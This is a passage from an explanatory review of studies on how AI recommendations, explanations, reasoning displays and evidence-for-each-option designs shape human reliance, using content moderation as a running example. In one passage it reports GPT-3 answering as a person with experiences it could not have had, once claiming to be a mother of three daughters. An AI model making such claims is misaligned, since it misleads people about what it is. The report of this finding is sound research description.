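GPT-4 recommended passing 42% of the proposals, while unaided screeners passed 68%. The gap was partly due to how the researchers set the pass mark. GPT-4 gave each proposal a confidence score on each criterion, and Lane and colleagues set the pass mark at 75%, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary, because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. Screeners still moved towards GPT-4's pass rate, passing 62% of proposals when they saw only its recommendation and 57% when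 they also saw a narrative.

The table shows how often screeners made the decision GPT-4 recommended. Unaided screeners never saw its recommendation, so their figures show how often screeners make the same decision on their own.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

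The recommendation alone raised agreement in every row. Adding the narrative raised it further only in the last row, by about 12 percentage points. Perhaps a narrative has less influence on objective criteria because the screener can check them. The screener can look for a prototype if GPT-4 finds none, but has nothing to look up if GPT-4 finds the proposal not good enough, so a fluent paragraph may decide the matter.

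Other explanations are possible. Screeners who saw the bare recommendation already agreed with 82% of the objective rejections, so narratives had less room to increase agreement. The proposals also differed, because the researchers could randomly assign the narratives but not the grounds on which GPT-4 rejected a proposal. Interviews with some of the staff suggested a third explanation. They often gave a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they saw no clear reason to reject it, and a narrative supplies a reason, whether or not it is a good one.

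Experience offered little protection. When GPT-4 recommended rejection, with or without a narrative, experts followed it about as readily as the students did.

These results seem to conflict with the trolley experiment, where arguments had no added effect on a subjective judgement. The results may differ because an argument can tell people more in some tasks than in others. The trolley dilemma fits into two sentences, and many adults can think of the case for either side themselves. A screener with a couple of minutes to read a long application may learn from the narrative about a weakness they hadn't noticed. Grant reviewers and busy moderators are probably more like the screener.

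### More agreement or better decisions

It would be good for screeners to agree with GPT-4 more often if its recommendations were sound. To test this, the researchers treated experts' assessments of the same proposals as correct and compared the screeners' decisions with them. On the subjective criteria, an "error" therefore means only that a screener disagreed with the experts.

The researchers changed their interpretation of the results between versions of the paper. In the early version, Lane and colleagues found that when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds and gave a narrative, screeners who clicked their mouse more were more likely to override it. They took this as an encouraging sign of scrutiny and called for training in "AI interaction expertise", the skill of questioning what an AI produces. Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) drew the same lesson in *The Narrative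 AI Advantage?*, a conference version of the work.

The clicks are weak evidence for this. People chose how much to click, so a screener who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have been searching for grounds to pass the proposal. The pattern also reversed when GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds without a narrative: screeners who clicked more were more likely to follow it. Overriding a recommendation also improves a decision only if the recommendation was wrong. In a supplementary analysis in the same version, screeners who saw bare recommendations picked better proposals, according to outside judges, than either unaided screeners or those who saw narratives.

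The emphasis had changed a year later, when Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, described a paradox in which explanations meant to strengthen people's judgement made them rely more on the AI. Both groups with AI help did better than unaided screeners, but those who saw narratives did no better than those who saw bare recommendations. Boussioux also said in an interview, Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, that AI improved screening with or without explanations.

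The newest version of the research reports worse results for narratives. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and narratives did not. The researchers now focus on "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly departs from a flawed recommendation. Narratives reduced these overrides. They made screeners particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, so screeners turned away more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. The consultancy Okoone, in its summary *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reports that the panel had four members and that narratives also reduced the number of weak proposals that got through.

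Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens to a proposal next. At MIT Solve, judges assess every proposal that passes the first screening, so they can still catch a weak one, but a promising proposal that the screeners reject is out of the competition. Wrongly taking down a post might matter less on a forum where members can appeal removals.

In every version, narratives increased agreement with GPT-4 but did not lead to better choices than bare recommendations did. The 2025 version also found that narratives led to better choices than no AI help, while the newest version reports that improvement only for bare recommendations.

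### When people know something the AI doesn't

Four experts' opinions are a debatable standard. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) used a firmer one in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, where 752 people acted as hiring managers in a task with right answers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined the correct decision.

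For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, which stood for what a manager might learn by meeting someone. The AI never had this third score, and the researchers told participants so. Participants made a decision on each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final. One group saw only the recommendation, a second group also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third group saw a longer version with three separate reasons.

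| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without personality scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with personality scores | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained with personality scores | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

In every group, people followed the AI less once they had the personality scores, and their decisions became more accurate. But those who read the AI's reasoning adjusted less, even though the AI had no information about personality fit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to use less of their own knowledge.

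The effect is modest, since a rise of about four percentage points in agreement is less than one decision per 20 candidates. Part of the lost accuracy may also come from how Chen and colleagues calculated the gain. They subtracted accuracy in the first phase from accuracy in the second. Reasoning slightly improved decisions in the first phase, when people knew no more than the AI, and this made the calculated gain smaller.

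Participants also saw tidier reasoning than the model had produced. Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning was too long to read, so the researchers prompted an LLM to condense it into a longer and a brief version. The longer version gave three reasons that all supported the final decision, written as if someone were working out the answer. The brief version kept only a first line of reasoning that led clearly to a decision. The test is fairly realistic, because many chatbots also show condensed reasoning, but it doesn't show how people respond when they can see a model's hesitations or its arguments for the other answer.

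DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a medical study that raises a similar concern, also on a task with right answers. Primary care doctors and laypeople looked at images of skin, and the results suggested that adding explanations to an AI's recommendation might do more harm than good in some situations.

Moderators know many things that an AI doesn't. The AI may see only the post, while the moderator remembers that the two members arguing are old friends, or that the thread began as a parody. The hiring experiment can't show whether a well-written case for removal would make a moderator neglect this context, because there is no formula behind the moderator's decision. But if the case did have that effect, the moderator would lose one of their main advantages over the AI.

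### Why people follow a verdict, and why reasons add to it

People often start from the first answer they see and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Schroeder and colleagues suggest it as a likely cause of their results, which fits, because the workers saw the suggestions alongside each quote before they had formed a view. Anchoring could also explain why the bare verdict influenced people in the trolley experiment, where everyone read the advice first. But neither experiment had a group that judged before seeing the AI's answer, so neither can separate anchoring from other causes.

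Anchoring on the verdict can't explain why reasons add influence, because people see the same verdict with or without them. In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning increased agreement even though participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Asking people to judge first may therefore weaken anchoring, but it doesn't stop the reasons from persuading them.

People may instead treat a fluent argument as a sign that the AI is competent, without checking how well it supports the answer, even though LLMs can argue fluently for a wrong one. The hiring experiment offers some support for this, since three reasons raised agreement no more than one did. This suggests that participants responded more to the presence of reasoning than to the strength of the case. At MIT Solve, the 2025 analysis found that screeners agreed more when a narrative was persuasive and consistent across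 the criteria. Lane and colleagues suspect that screeners used this coherence as a shortcut.

This explanation doesn't fit the trolley experiment. Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 on average with an argument and 3.29 without.

The people who followed the advice regarded ChatGPT as less of a moral authority than the moral advisor, but they rated the same advice as more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it (4.31 against 3.79 when the advice included an argument). Krügel and colleagues think that people took the advice first and justified it afterwards, and that those who couldn't point to the advisor's authority credited the advice itself.

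This evidence is indirect. The ratings come only from people who followed the advice, and those who follow a chatbot may differ from those who follow a moral advisor. Even so, designers should be wary of asking users whether an explanation convinced them, because some who say yes would have followed the verdict without one.

Krügel and colleagues suspect that their participants mainly wanted relief from an unpleasant choice between two bad outcomes, which any advice could offer. In routine work, people may accept a verdict to save effort. The timings give this idea little support, since suggestions did not make the crowdworkers faster, and screeners at MIT Solve took about as long in every condition. But the countdown may have evened out the screeners' times, and people can spend as long on a task while thinking less about it. The newest MIT Solve version, as Wright quotes it, blames narratives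 for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification", which combines persuasion with saved effort. A screener who has read a paragraph about a proposal's flaws may feel that someone has already done the checking.

Saved effort is a weaker explanation for the hiring results. Participants had already worked out their own answer, and they earned money if their final one was right. Chen and colleagues also made the group that saw no reasoning wait as long as the group that saw one paragraph, so waiting time can't explain the difference. Participants may still have found it easier to give in than to think again.

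A designer who removes the reasons may therefore leave much of the verdict's influence in place, as happened with the trolley dilemma. Making people judge first deals with a different part of the problem, and the hiring experiment suggests that reasons will still sway them.

### Drawing the reasons as a graph

If smooth prose persuades people partly because they don't examine it, a different layout might make a rationale easier to examine. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned LLM rationales into diagrams. Each box holds a short statement, and lines show which statements support or oppose others on the way to a conclusion. They compared the diagrams with text containing the same statements, so the results reflect the layout rather than the content.

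The 204 participants each worked on 15 puzzles that had right answers. About half got logic puzzles in words, such as using a list of someone's movements that day to work out when they could have gone to the park. The others got visual puzzles where they had to find the rules behind a pattern of shapes. Participants gave an answer, read a rationale as text or as a graph, and could then change their answer. Each rationale supported an answer, though the screen showed no separate recommendation. In five of the 15 puzzles, the answer it supported was wrong.

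On the logic puzzles, people who saw graphs followed the AI's wrong answers less often than people who read text, by 14 percentage points overall and by 20 on hard puzzles. Graphs had no clear benefit on easy puzzles. Wang and colleagues say graphs reduced "over-trust", but they measured over-reliance. People who saw graphs also replaced more of the AI's wrong answers with right ones.

On the visual puzzles, graphs made people 19 percentage points more likely to reject the AI's correct answers and 23 points less likely to correct its errors.

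Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different demands of the two kinds of puzzle. A logic puzzle is a chain of statements, and a graph can make a bad link easy to spot. To check a claim about a pattern of shapes, people have to look back at the picture, and the graph didn't help with that. People spent less time on each visual puzzle with a graph than with text (28 seconds against 37), and Wang and colleagues think the graph gave them a false sense of understanding. That can't be the whole explanation, because people with graphs did not clearly follow more wrong answers. They did reject more right ones, which suggests that the graphs confused people more than they persuaded them.

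The benefit on logic puzzles appeared mainly among people who said they enjoy thinking hard. Across both kinds of puzzle, these people were also more likely to reject correct answers when they saw a graph, so some of their gain may have come from general scepticism. Everyone in the experiment saw a rationale, so the results don't show whether either format is better than no rationale.

A graph could help a moderator with the factual steps in an argument. If the case for removing the courage post rests on the claim that the forum has removed similar posts, showing that claim in its own box encourages the moderator to check it. A graph would probably help less with questions of value, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs between values may not break down into separate steps.

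For both kinds of puzzle, participants preferred the format that helped them less. They were more satisfied with text on the logic puzzles and with graphs on the visual ones. A designer who chose the format users said they liked would have chosen wrongly both times, but could have caught the mistake by checking the error rates. Subjective judgements have no error rates, so a designer could easily end up relying on what users say they like.

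## Showing the evidence for each option without recommending one

A designer can have the system give reasons without a verdict, as in Miller's evaluative AI. The person picks an option to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it.

Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The system lists seven possible diagnoses and puts the three most plausible in bold, without saying which is most likely. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the screen shows the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour). The doctor can then select melanoma and see a similar list.

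An ordinary explanation gives evidence for the recommended option and against the others. Miller wants evidence for and against every option, and cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in support. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best ones settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it, which a recommendation rarely includes.

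The system still gives some advice, because it decides which diagnoses to put in bold. If the right diagnosis isn't in bold, the doctor may never open it.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Le and colleagues built a version of evaluative AI that measures evidence with a statistic called *weight of evidence*:

weight of evidence = ln (probability of the feature if the option is right ÷ probability of the feature if the option is wrong)

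Here ln is the natural logarithm. A positive weight supports the option, a negative one counts against it, and zero does neither. The system can add the weights of several features if having one feature doesn't make another more likely, both among cases where the option is right and among cases where it is wrong. Otherwise it counts some evidence twice.

Suppose a forum wants to estimate whether its past moderators would have removed the "courage uncommon in a woman" post. It starts from even odds. In its records, compliments that treat a virtue as rare in women are three times as common among removed posts as among posts that stayed up. Quotations from books are half as common among removed posts as among posts that stayed up.

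| Feature of the post | How common among removed posts, relative to the rest | Weight of evidence for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a virtue as rare in women | 3 times | ln 3 = +1.10 |
| Quotes a book | 0.5 times | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| Both together | 1.5 times | +0.41 |

The even odds become 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%.

Le and colleagues then add the person's own view of what matters. They multiply each weight by an importance before adding:

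total = (importance of feature 1 × weight 1) + (importance of feature 2 × weight 2) + …

In their example, a clinician looks at an image of skin in which the model has given a lot of weight to dense hair. The clinician knows the hair is irrelevant and sets its importance to zero. If the moderator does the same with the first feature of the post, only the −0.69 remains, so the odds become 1 to 2 and the figure falls from 60% to 33%. If the moderator instead ignores the fact that the phrase comes from a book, the figure rises from 60% to 75%.

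This weighting can depend on values as well as facts. The clinician is correcting a factual mistake, since hair doesn't cause cancer. But the moderator may set an importance to zero because they believe a well-meant compliment shouldn't count against a member, and no fact can show that this setting is wrong. Two moderators can accept the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions because they weight it differently.

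The two percentages also mean different things. The 60% is an estimate of what past moderators would have done, which the forum could test against its records. The 33% represents one moderator's priorities, so showing it as a probability would be misleading. Even the 60% depends partly on values, because the records reflect what earlier moderators cared about.

### Explanations without recommendations

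*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested a simpler way to withhold the verdict before anyone had tested evaluative AI. People saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat, so the task had a right answer. Each nutritional fact came up in three questions. People answered the first alone, the second with help from a simulated AI, and the third alone, to show whether they had learned anything.

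The researchers measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who went from 50% correct to 75%, for example, scored 0.5. Each experiment had different participants, so the last column shows how much people in that experiment learned when they had no AI help and were told only whether they were right.

| What the AI showed | Improvement with help | Learning afterwards | Learning without AI |
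|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after the person had answered | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but only people who saw the explanation alone learned clearly more than the comparison group. A replication confirmed this. Gajos and Mamykina think people who had to work out the answer paid more attention to the explanation. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not have the same effect, perhaps because people then simply accepted or rejected the AI's answer.

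People had little to work out, though, since someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat only has to find the meal with the avocado. The AI was also always right, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a bad explanation. People who said they enjoy thinking hard learned more from the explanations (0.39) than those who enjoy it less (0.26).

### Evidence on house prices

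Le and colleagues tested showing people evidence for every option, using an AI that was often wrong. They asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. Le and colleagues call the task "somewhat subjective", but it had right answers, because they marked people's judgements against prices in a housing dataset.

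One group saw the AI's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction, so they did not know which price range the weights described. The third group could see the weights for all three price ranges, but not the prediction.

| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
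| Evidence for an unnamed option | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for every option | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The *Brier score* measures whether people are confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. It is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 80% confident scores 0.04 if they are right and 0.64 if they are wrong, so lower is better. A person who put 50% on every answer would score 0.25, which is better than any of the three groups scored. The task was harder than usual because Le and colleagues chose houses on which the AI was wrong half the time.

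Compared with a recommendation, evidence for every option reduced agreement with the AI's wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and with its right predictions by about 7 points. People who saw evidence for an unnamed option agreed with its right predictions much less often, probably because they found the evidence hard to interpret, but in the nutrition experiment the explanation clearly indicated an answer. A designer who hides the recommendation should therefore still say which option each piece of evidence supports.

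In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for every option drew on it more than the other two groups, who relied more on the facts about the house. Some also noticed when two price ranges had similar support and took this to mean that the model's prediction was uncertain.

People who saw evidence for every option took about as long as the others, roughly 18 minutes in total. They did not report feeling significantly more in control than people who saw a recommendation, although greater control is one of Miller's main arguments for evaluative AI. Each person saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. The experiment had no group without AI help, so it can't show whether the evidence improved on people's own judgement.

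### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether it is worth giving up some agreement with right predictions depends on how often the AI is right. Le and colleagues do not work this out, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and people's rates of over-reliance and under-reliance stay the same, then the percentage of decisions with misplaced reliance is:

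with a recommendation: 73.9 × (1 − *p*) + 17.8 × *p*

with evidence for every option: 53.3 × (1 − *p*) + 24.4 × *p*

The recommendation and the evidence produce equal misplaced reliance when 20.6 × (1 − *p*) = 6.6 × *p*, where *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right. This gives *p* = 20.6 ÷ 27.2, or about 76%. If the AI is right more often than that, the recommendation produces less misplaced reliance. With an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, the rate of misplaced reliance is 46% for the recommendation and 39% for the evidence. With one that is right 90% of the time, the rates are 23% and 27%.

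The 76% figure is only a guide. People who use an accurate AI for a while may start to follow it more often, which would change the rates. The calculation also treats both kinds of misplaced reliance as equally harmful, which they may not be.

It doesn't count wrong answers either. Someone who rejects a wrong prediction of "low" can still choose the wrong range from the remaining two. If only half of such rejections led to the right answer, the recommendation would produce fewer wrong answers when the AI was right more than about 61% of the time.

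### An experiment that found no improvement

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI in another task with right answers. In Germany, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each one, such as age, working hours and whether the person had a degree. The evaluative AI group could press one button to see the evidence for an above-median income and another to see the evidence against it.

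| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation (a probability) | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so the recommendation did not clearly help either. All the groups shown evidence took significantly longer than people who worked alone.

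The AI's accuracy may explain much of the contrast with the house-price experiment. It was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool, or 75%. That is almost exactly the break-even point, at which the rates from the house-price experiment imply that a recommendation and evidence would work about equally well. The model was also only slightly better than people working alone, with a Brier score of 0.178 against their 0.200, so they could gain little from its evidence.

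The income question also had only two answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other, and people had no further options to explore. With three price ranges or seven diagnoses, people can learn something new by examining each option.

Having to click buttons to see the evidence may also have mattered. Of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group, 57 opened the evidence in every round, and the rest skipped some or all of it. But people who saw the evidence automatically did not do significantly better than people without AI, so the buttons can't be the whole explanation.

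The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, such as the advantage in Brier score that Le and colleagues found. Kornowicz chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, and each person made only four estimates. But the evaluative AI group had the worst average score, so the results don't suggest a benefit that the experiment failed to detect.

When describing how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, while the evaluative AI group mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suspects that the evaluative AI group left some of the thinking to the AI, even though it made no recommendation. They may also have mentioned fewer facts because they were describing the AI's evidence instead.

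### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026) tested this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, using word puzzles with right answers. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time.

They measured how much evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present, using a statistic called the *criterion*:

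criterion = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false ones. Z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, where 50% becomes zero. Someone who accepts 60% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a criterion of about 0.29, while someone who accepts 71% and 29% has a criterion of zero. If half the themes are real, both are right about 70% of the time, but the second person makes more false accusations and misses fewer real cases.

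Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation had a lower criterion than people working alone, even if they could also explore other interpretations. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no more stable.

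Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it wasn't necessarily harmful. People working alone were very cautious, with a criterion well above zero, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether false accusations or missed cases do more damage.

### A recommendation added to the information

A study of emergency care gives some reason to keep a recommendation alongside the evidence. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians who treat injured children to decide, under time pressure, whether the children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers marked each decision right or wrong. The AI either gave no help, summarised the patient's information and flagged abnormal findings, or did this and also made a recommendation, which was wrong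 a quarter of the time.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and a recommendation as without AI. The summary alone did not significantly improve the odds. But the difference between having the summary alone and having both wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the recommendation helped.

The timing of the recommendation is another reason to think that some of its apparent benefit may be chance. It appeared only at the end of each case, but even among the final answers that clinicians chose before then, 64% were right in the cases with a recommendation, compared with 55% in those with the summary alone.

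The summary also wasn't evaluative AI in Miller's sense, because it didn't sort the findings into evidence for and against each treatment. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest the summary may not have challenged clinicians' first ideas the way a conflicting recommendation did. Evidence against the clinician's own choice might provide that challenge without a recommendation, but they didn't test this.

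### Whether people check the evidence

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, in which case the evidence can't help them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured how often people looked at the evidence. They gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, all of which had right answers. The AI's verdict was always on the screen, along with two documents that people could open. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

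Warren and colleagues were struck by how much people read when 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. Kornowicz saw almost the same behaviour, with 63% of people opening the evidence in every round, but called their use of it limited. Warren and colleagues were comparing their result with earlier studies, in which people followed links to sources no more than 28% of the time. Placing the documents inside the task, so that nobody had to leave the page, probably helped.

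People used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. We can't tell whether the documents caused this difference, because everyone could open them, so there was no comparison group. People who chose to do more research also never had to give an answer of their own.

Some people in the experiment read a justification of the AI's verdict, some read an account of why the AI was uncertain, and others saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdict, but people who received one read less. Every document was opened by 83% of those without an explanation, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people seem to have read the explanation's summary of the evidence instead of all the documents.

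*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also found that explanations and sources had different effects, in an experiment with 308 people that used objective questions. Explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, both right and wrong. When the LLM gave sources, people relied less on its wrong answers. A moderator may therefore be better off with a link to the forum's past decisions than with a paragraph describing them.

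People can still misjudge the evidence they read. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names, and some participants treated documents containing statistics as more credible even though they didn't know where the numbers came from.

The hospital study *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* followed clinicians who wanted to check an AI's verdict against what they could see themselves. The AI used three-minute videos of infants to estimate their risk of cerebral palsy, a condition that affects movement. Clinicians saw the estimate only after deciding on the next step in a child's care.

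When the AI estimated a 1% risk for a child who slightly worried the clinicians, one of them asked to see what in the video had led to that estimate. The developers, who had expected the clinicians to ask how the model worked, added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video. For the next infant, the clinicians went straight to a stretch with a higher risk, saw a clenched fist, and explained that this is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

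The eighth infant was a harder test. The AI estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. They watched the video again and did a further movement assessment, on which the child did not do very well. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The system gave a verdict, and its graph was a series of smaller verdicts, so this wasn't strictly evaluative AI. The system was useful because it showed experts where to look. The study can't show whether the experts' judgements became more accurate, because it included only nine infants and clinicians usually can't diagnose the condition with confidence until age one or two.

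### When the evidence points to the wrong option

In an experiment by Le and colleagues, one house had a high price, but the model's evidence counted strongly against "high" and entirely in favour of "medium". Every participant chose "medium" when shown this evidence, which Le and colleagues call deceptive.

Hiding the recommendation offers little protection here, because the evidence comes from the same model. The three price ranges were equally common in the data, so the model's prediction was the range with the largest total weight, and anyone who added up the weights would have found it. People are better protected when the totals are close, or when they know something that the model doesn't.

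An LLM can instead argue for each option, regardless of which one it would choose. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims. When they read an LLM's explanation of its own answer, they followed the LLM too often when it was wrong. This happened less when the LLM explained both why the claim might be true and why it might be false. But people who read both explanations did not do significantly better than people using a search engine.

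In two-sided arguments, fluent wording can make a weak option look nearly as good as a strong one. Sources that people can open make unsupported arguments easier to spot.

### Evidence for a decision that has no right answer

Neither the 76% break-even point nor the gains in accuracy apply to the courage post, because answers about such posts can't be scored as right or wrong. The extra time does carry over. Evidence added about 20 seconds to each word puzzle, and a similar delay on each post would add up over a moderator's shift.

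The change in people's threshold could also occur among forum moderators. A forum can't measure this by counting hits and false alarms, but it can compare how many posts moderators remove with a recommendation, with evidence alone and with no AI. If only the recommendation changes the removal rate, the AI is altering how strictly moderators apply the rule, and the forum can decide whether it wants that.

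When no option is wrong, a list of accurate points can still deceive people by leaving out something that matters or giving three versions of the same objection. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose a system that would let people correct such problems. The system links arguments in a network, gives each argument and link a weight, and calculates how well supported each option is. People can change the weights or add arguments. For example, a moderator could add that the two members in the thread are old friends, which the AI had no way of knowing.

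The proposal is untested, and it still ranks the options, which is a kind of verdict. In a medical example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a drug to open the airways gets 0.31. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preferences rather than a final decision, but people may still follow whichever option is ranked first.

They also require that adding a supporting argument never lower an option's rank. That makes sense for symptoms, but in a dispute about a post, an AI could move "remove" up the ranking by splitting one objection into three. Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing methods keep a ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly.

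Miller acknowledges a gap that is more basic for subjective judgements. In a table comparing kinds of decision support, Miller does not list evaluative AI as helping people work out how much an outcome matters to those it affects. A surgeon in the trauma study made a similar point about AI recommendations: "Many of these decisions are based on values and not data." A moderator can learn from evidence that the phrase comes from a book and that the forum removed two similar posts last year. But unless someone includes viewpoints grounded in different values, the evidence won't show how the compliment feels to a woman reading the thread, or how much that should count.

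A designer can still use the method for the factual part of the decision. The screen could list the facts that bear on removing the post and on keeping it, link each to its source thread, rule or past decision, and leave out the totals. The moderator could then mark which facts matter most. If two moderators agree on the facts but mark different ones as most important, they have found a difference in values that the forum can discuss.

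## Offering several viewpoints

A designer can ask an LLM to reason from several positions, such as those of a woman who reads the "courage uncommon in a woman" post and the member who wrote it, or train a model on particular people's past judgements to predict what each of them would think of a new post. The LLM gives reasons, though they may not be any real person's, while the trained model predicts real people's judgements without explaining them.

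### Perspectives in LLM answers

Aoyagui and colleagues compared how people and LLMs judged 101 scenarios of subtle sexism, a task with no right answer. They asked each of 104 people in the United States whether five or six of the scenarios were sexist, and why or why not. They also put every scenario to four LLMs, three times each.

The researchers coded each answer by its stance and by whose position it considered. They coded it as including the victim's perspective if it discussed harm, or the lack of it, to the people affected. They coded it as including the perpetrator's perspective if it discussed the accused person's intentions or background, and the decision-maker's if it referred to the writer's own beliefs or experiences.

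| | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance: sexist | 53% | 36% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Stance: not sexist | 38% | 49% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Stance: depends | 6% | 11% | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| No stance | 3% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| Victim's perspective | 15% | 26% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Perpetrator's perspective | 28% | 35% | 34% | 43% | 41% |
| Decision-maker's perspective | 14% | 38% | 11% | 2% | 4% |

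Some answers took no perspective. People combined several in only 6% of their answers, while Llama 3.1 did so in 39%.

The three newer models considered the victim in most of their answers, which people seldom did. They also called far fewer scenarios "not sexist" and more often answered that it depends. GPT-3 was closer to the human answers, but it sometimes cited experiences it could not have had, once claiming to be a mother of three daughters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the first person mainly to state that an AI has no opinions.

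In more than 70% of scenarios, each of the newer models included a perspective that none of the human answers did, usually the victim's. An LLM might therefore bring up a perspective that a moderator had missed. But the study had only about three usable human answers per scenario, some of them very short, and people may have considered the victim without writing about it.

Asking the same LLM again adds little. On average, a newer model repeated its stance on a scenario 83% or 84% of the time, while different people agreed 78% of the time. The perspectives in the newer models' repeated answers also overlapped more, scoring 0.57 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.29 for different people's answers. One answer from a newer LLM may contain more perspectives than one person's, but its repeated answers vary less than answers from different people.

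GPT-3 dates from 2020 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, so the figures are better evidence that models differ than of what a current model would write.

### How much of the range newer models cover

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the views people hold appear in an LLM's answer. They call the set of reasonable answers to a question its *Overton window*, after a term for the range of views acceptable in public debate. Their 60 questions were mostly about values, and included whether to tighten gun control and whether to leave a job with a poor work-life balance.

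A total of 1,208 people in the United States each answered three questions. For each one they wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight LLMs represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5:

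coverage = viewpoints the answer covers ÷ all viewpoints found

The gun control question had six viewpoints, so an answer that covers two scores 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. If about 61% of people hold one of those two views and 5% hold the other, the score weighted by popularity is 0.66.

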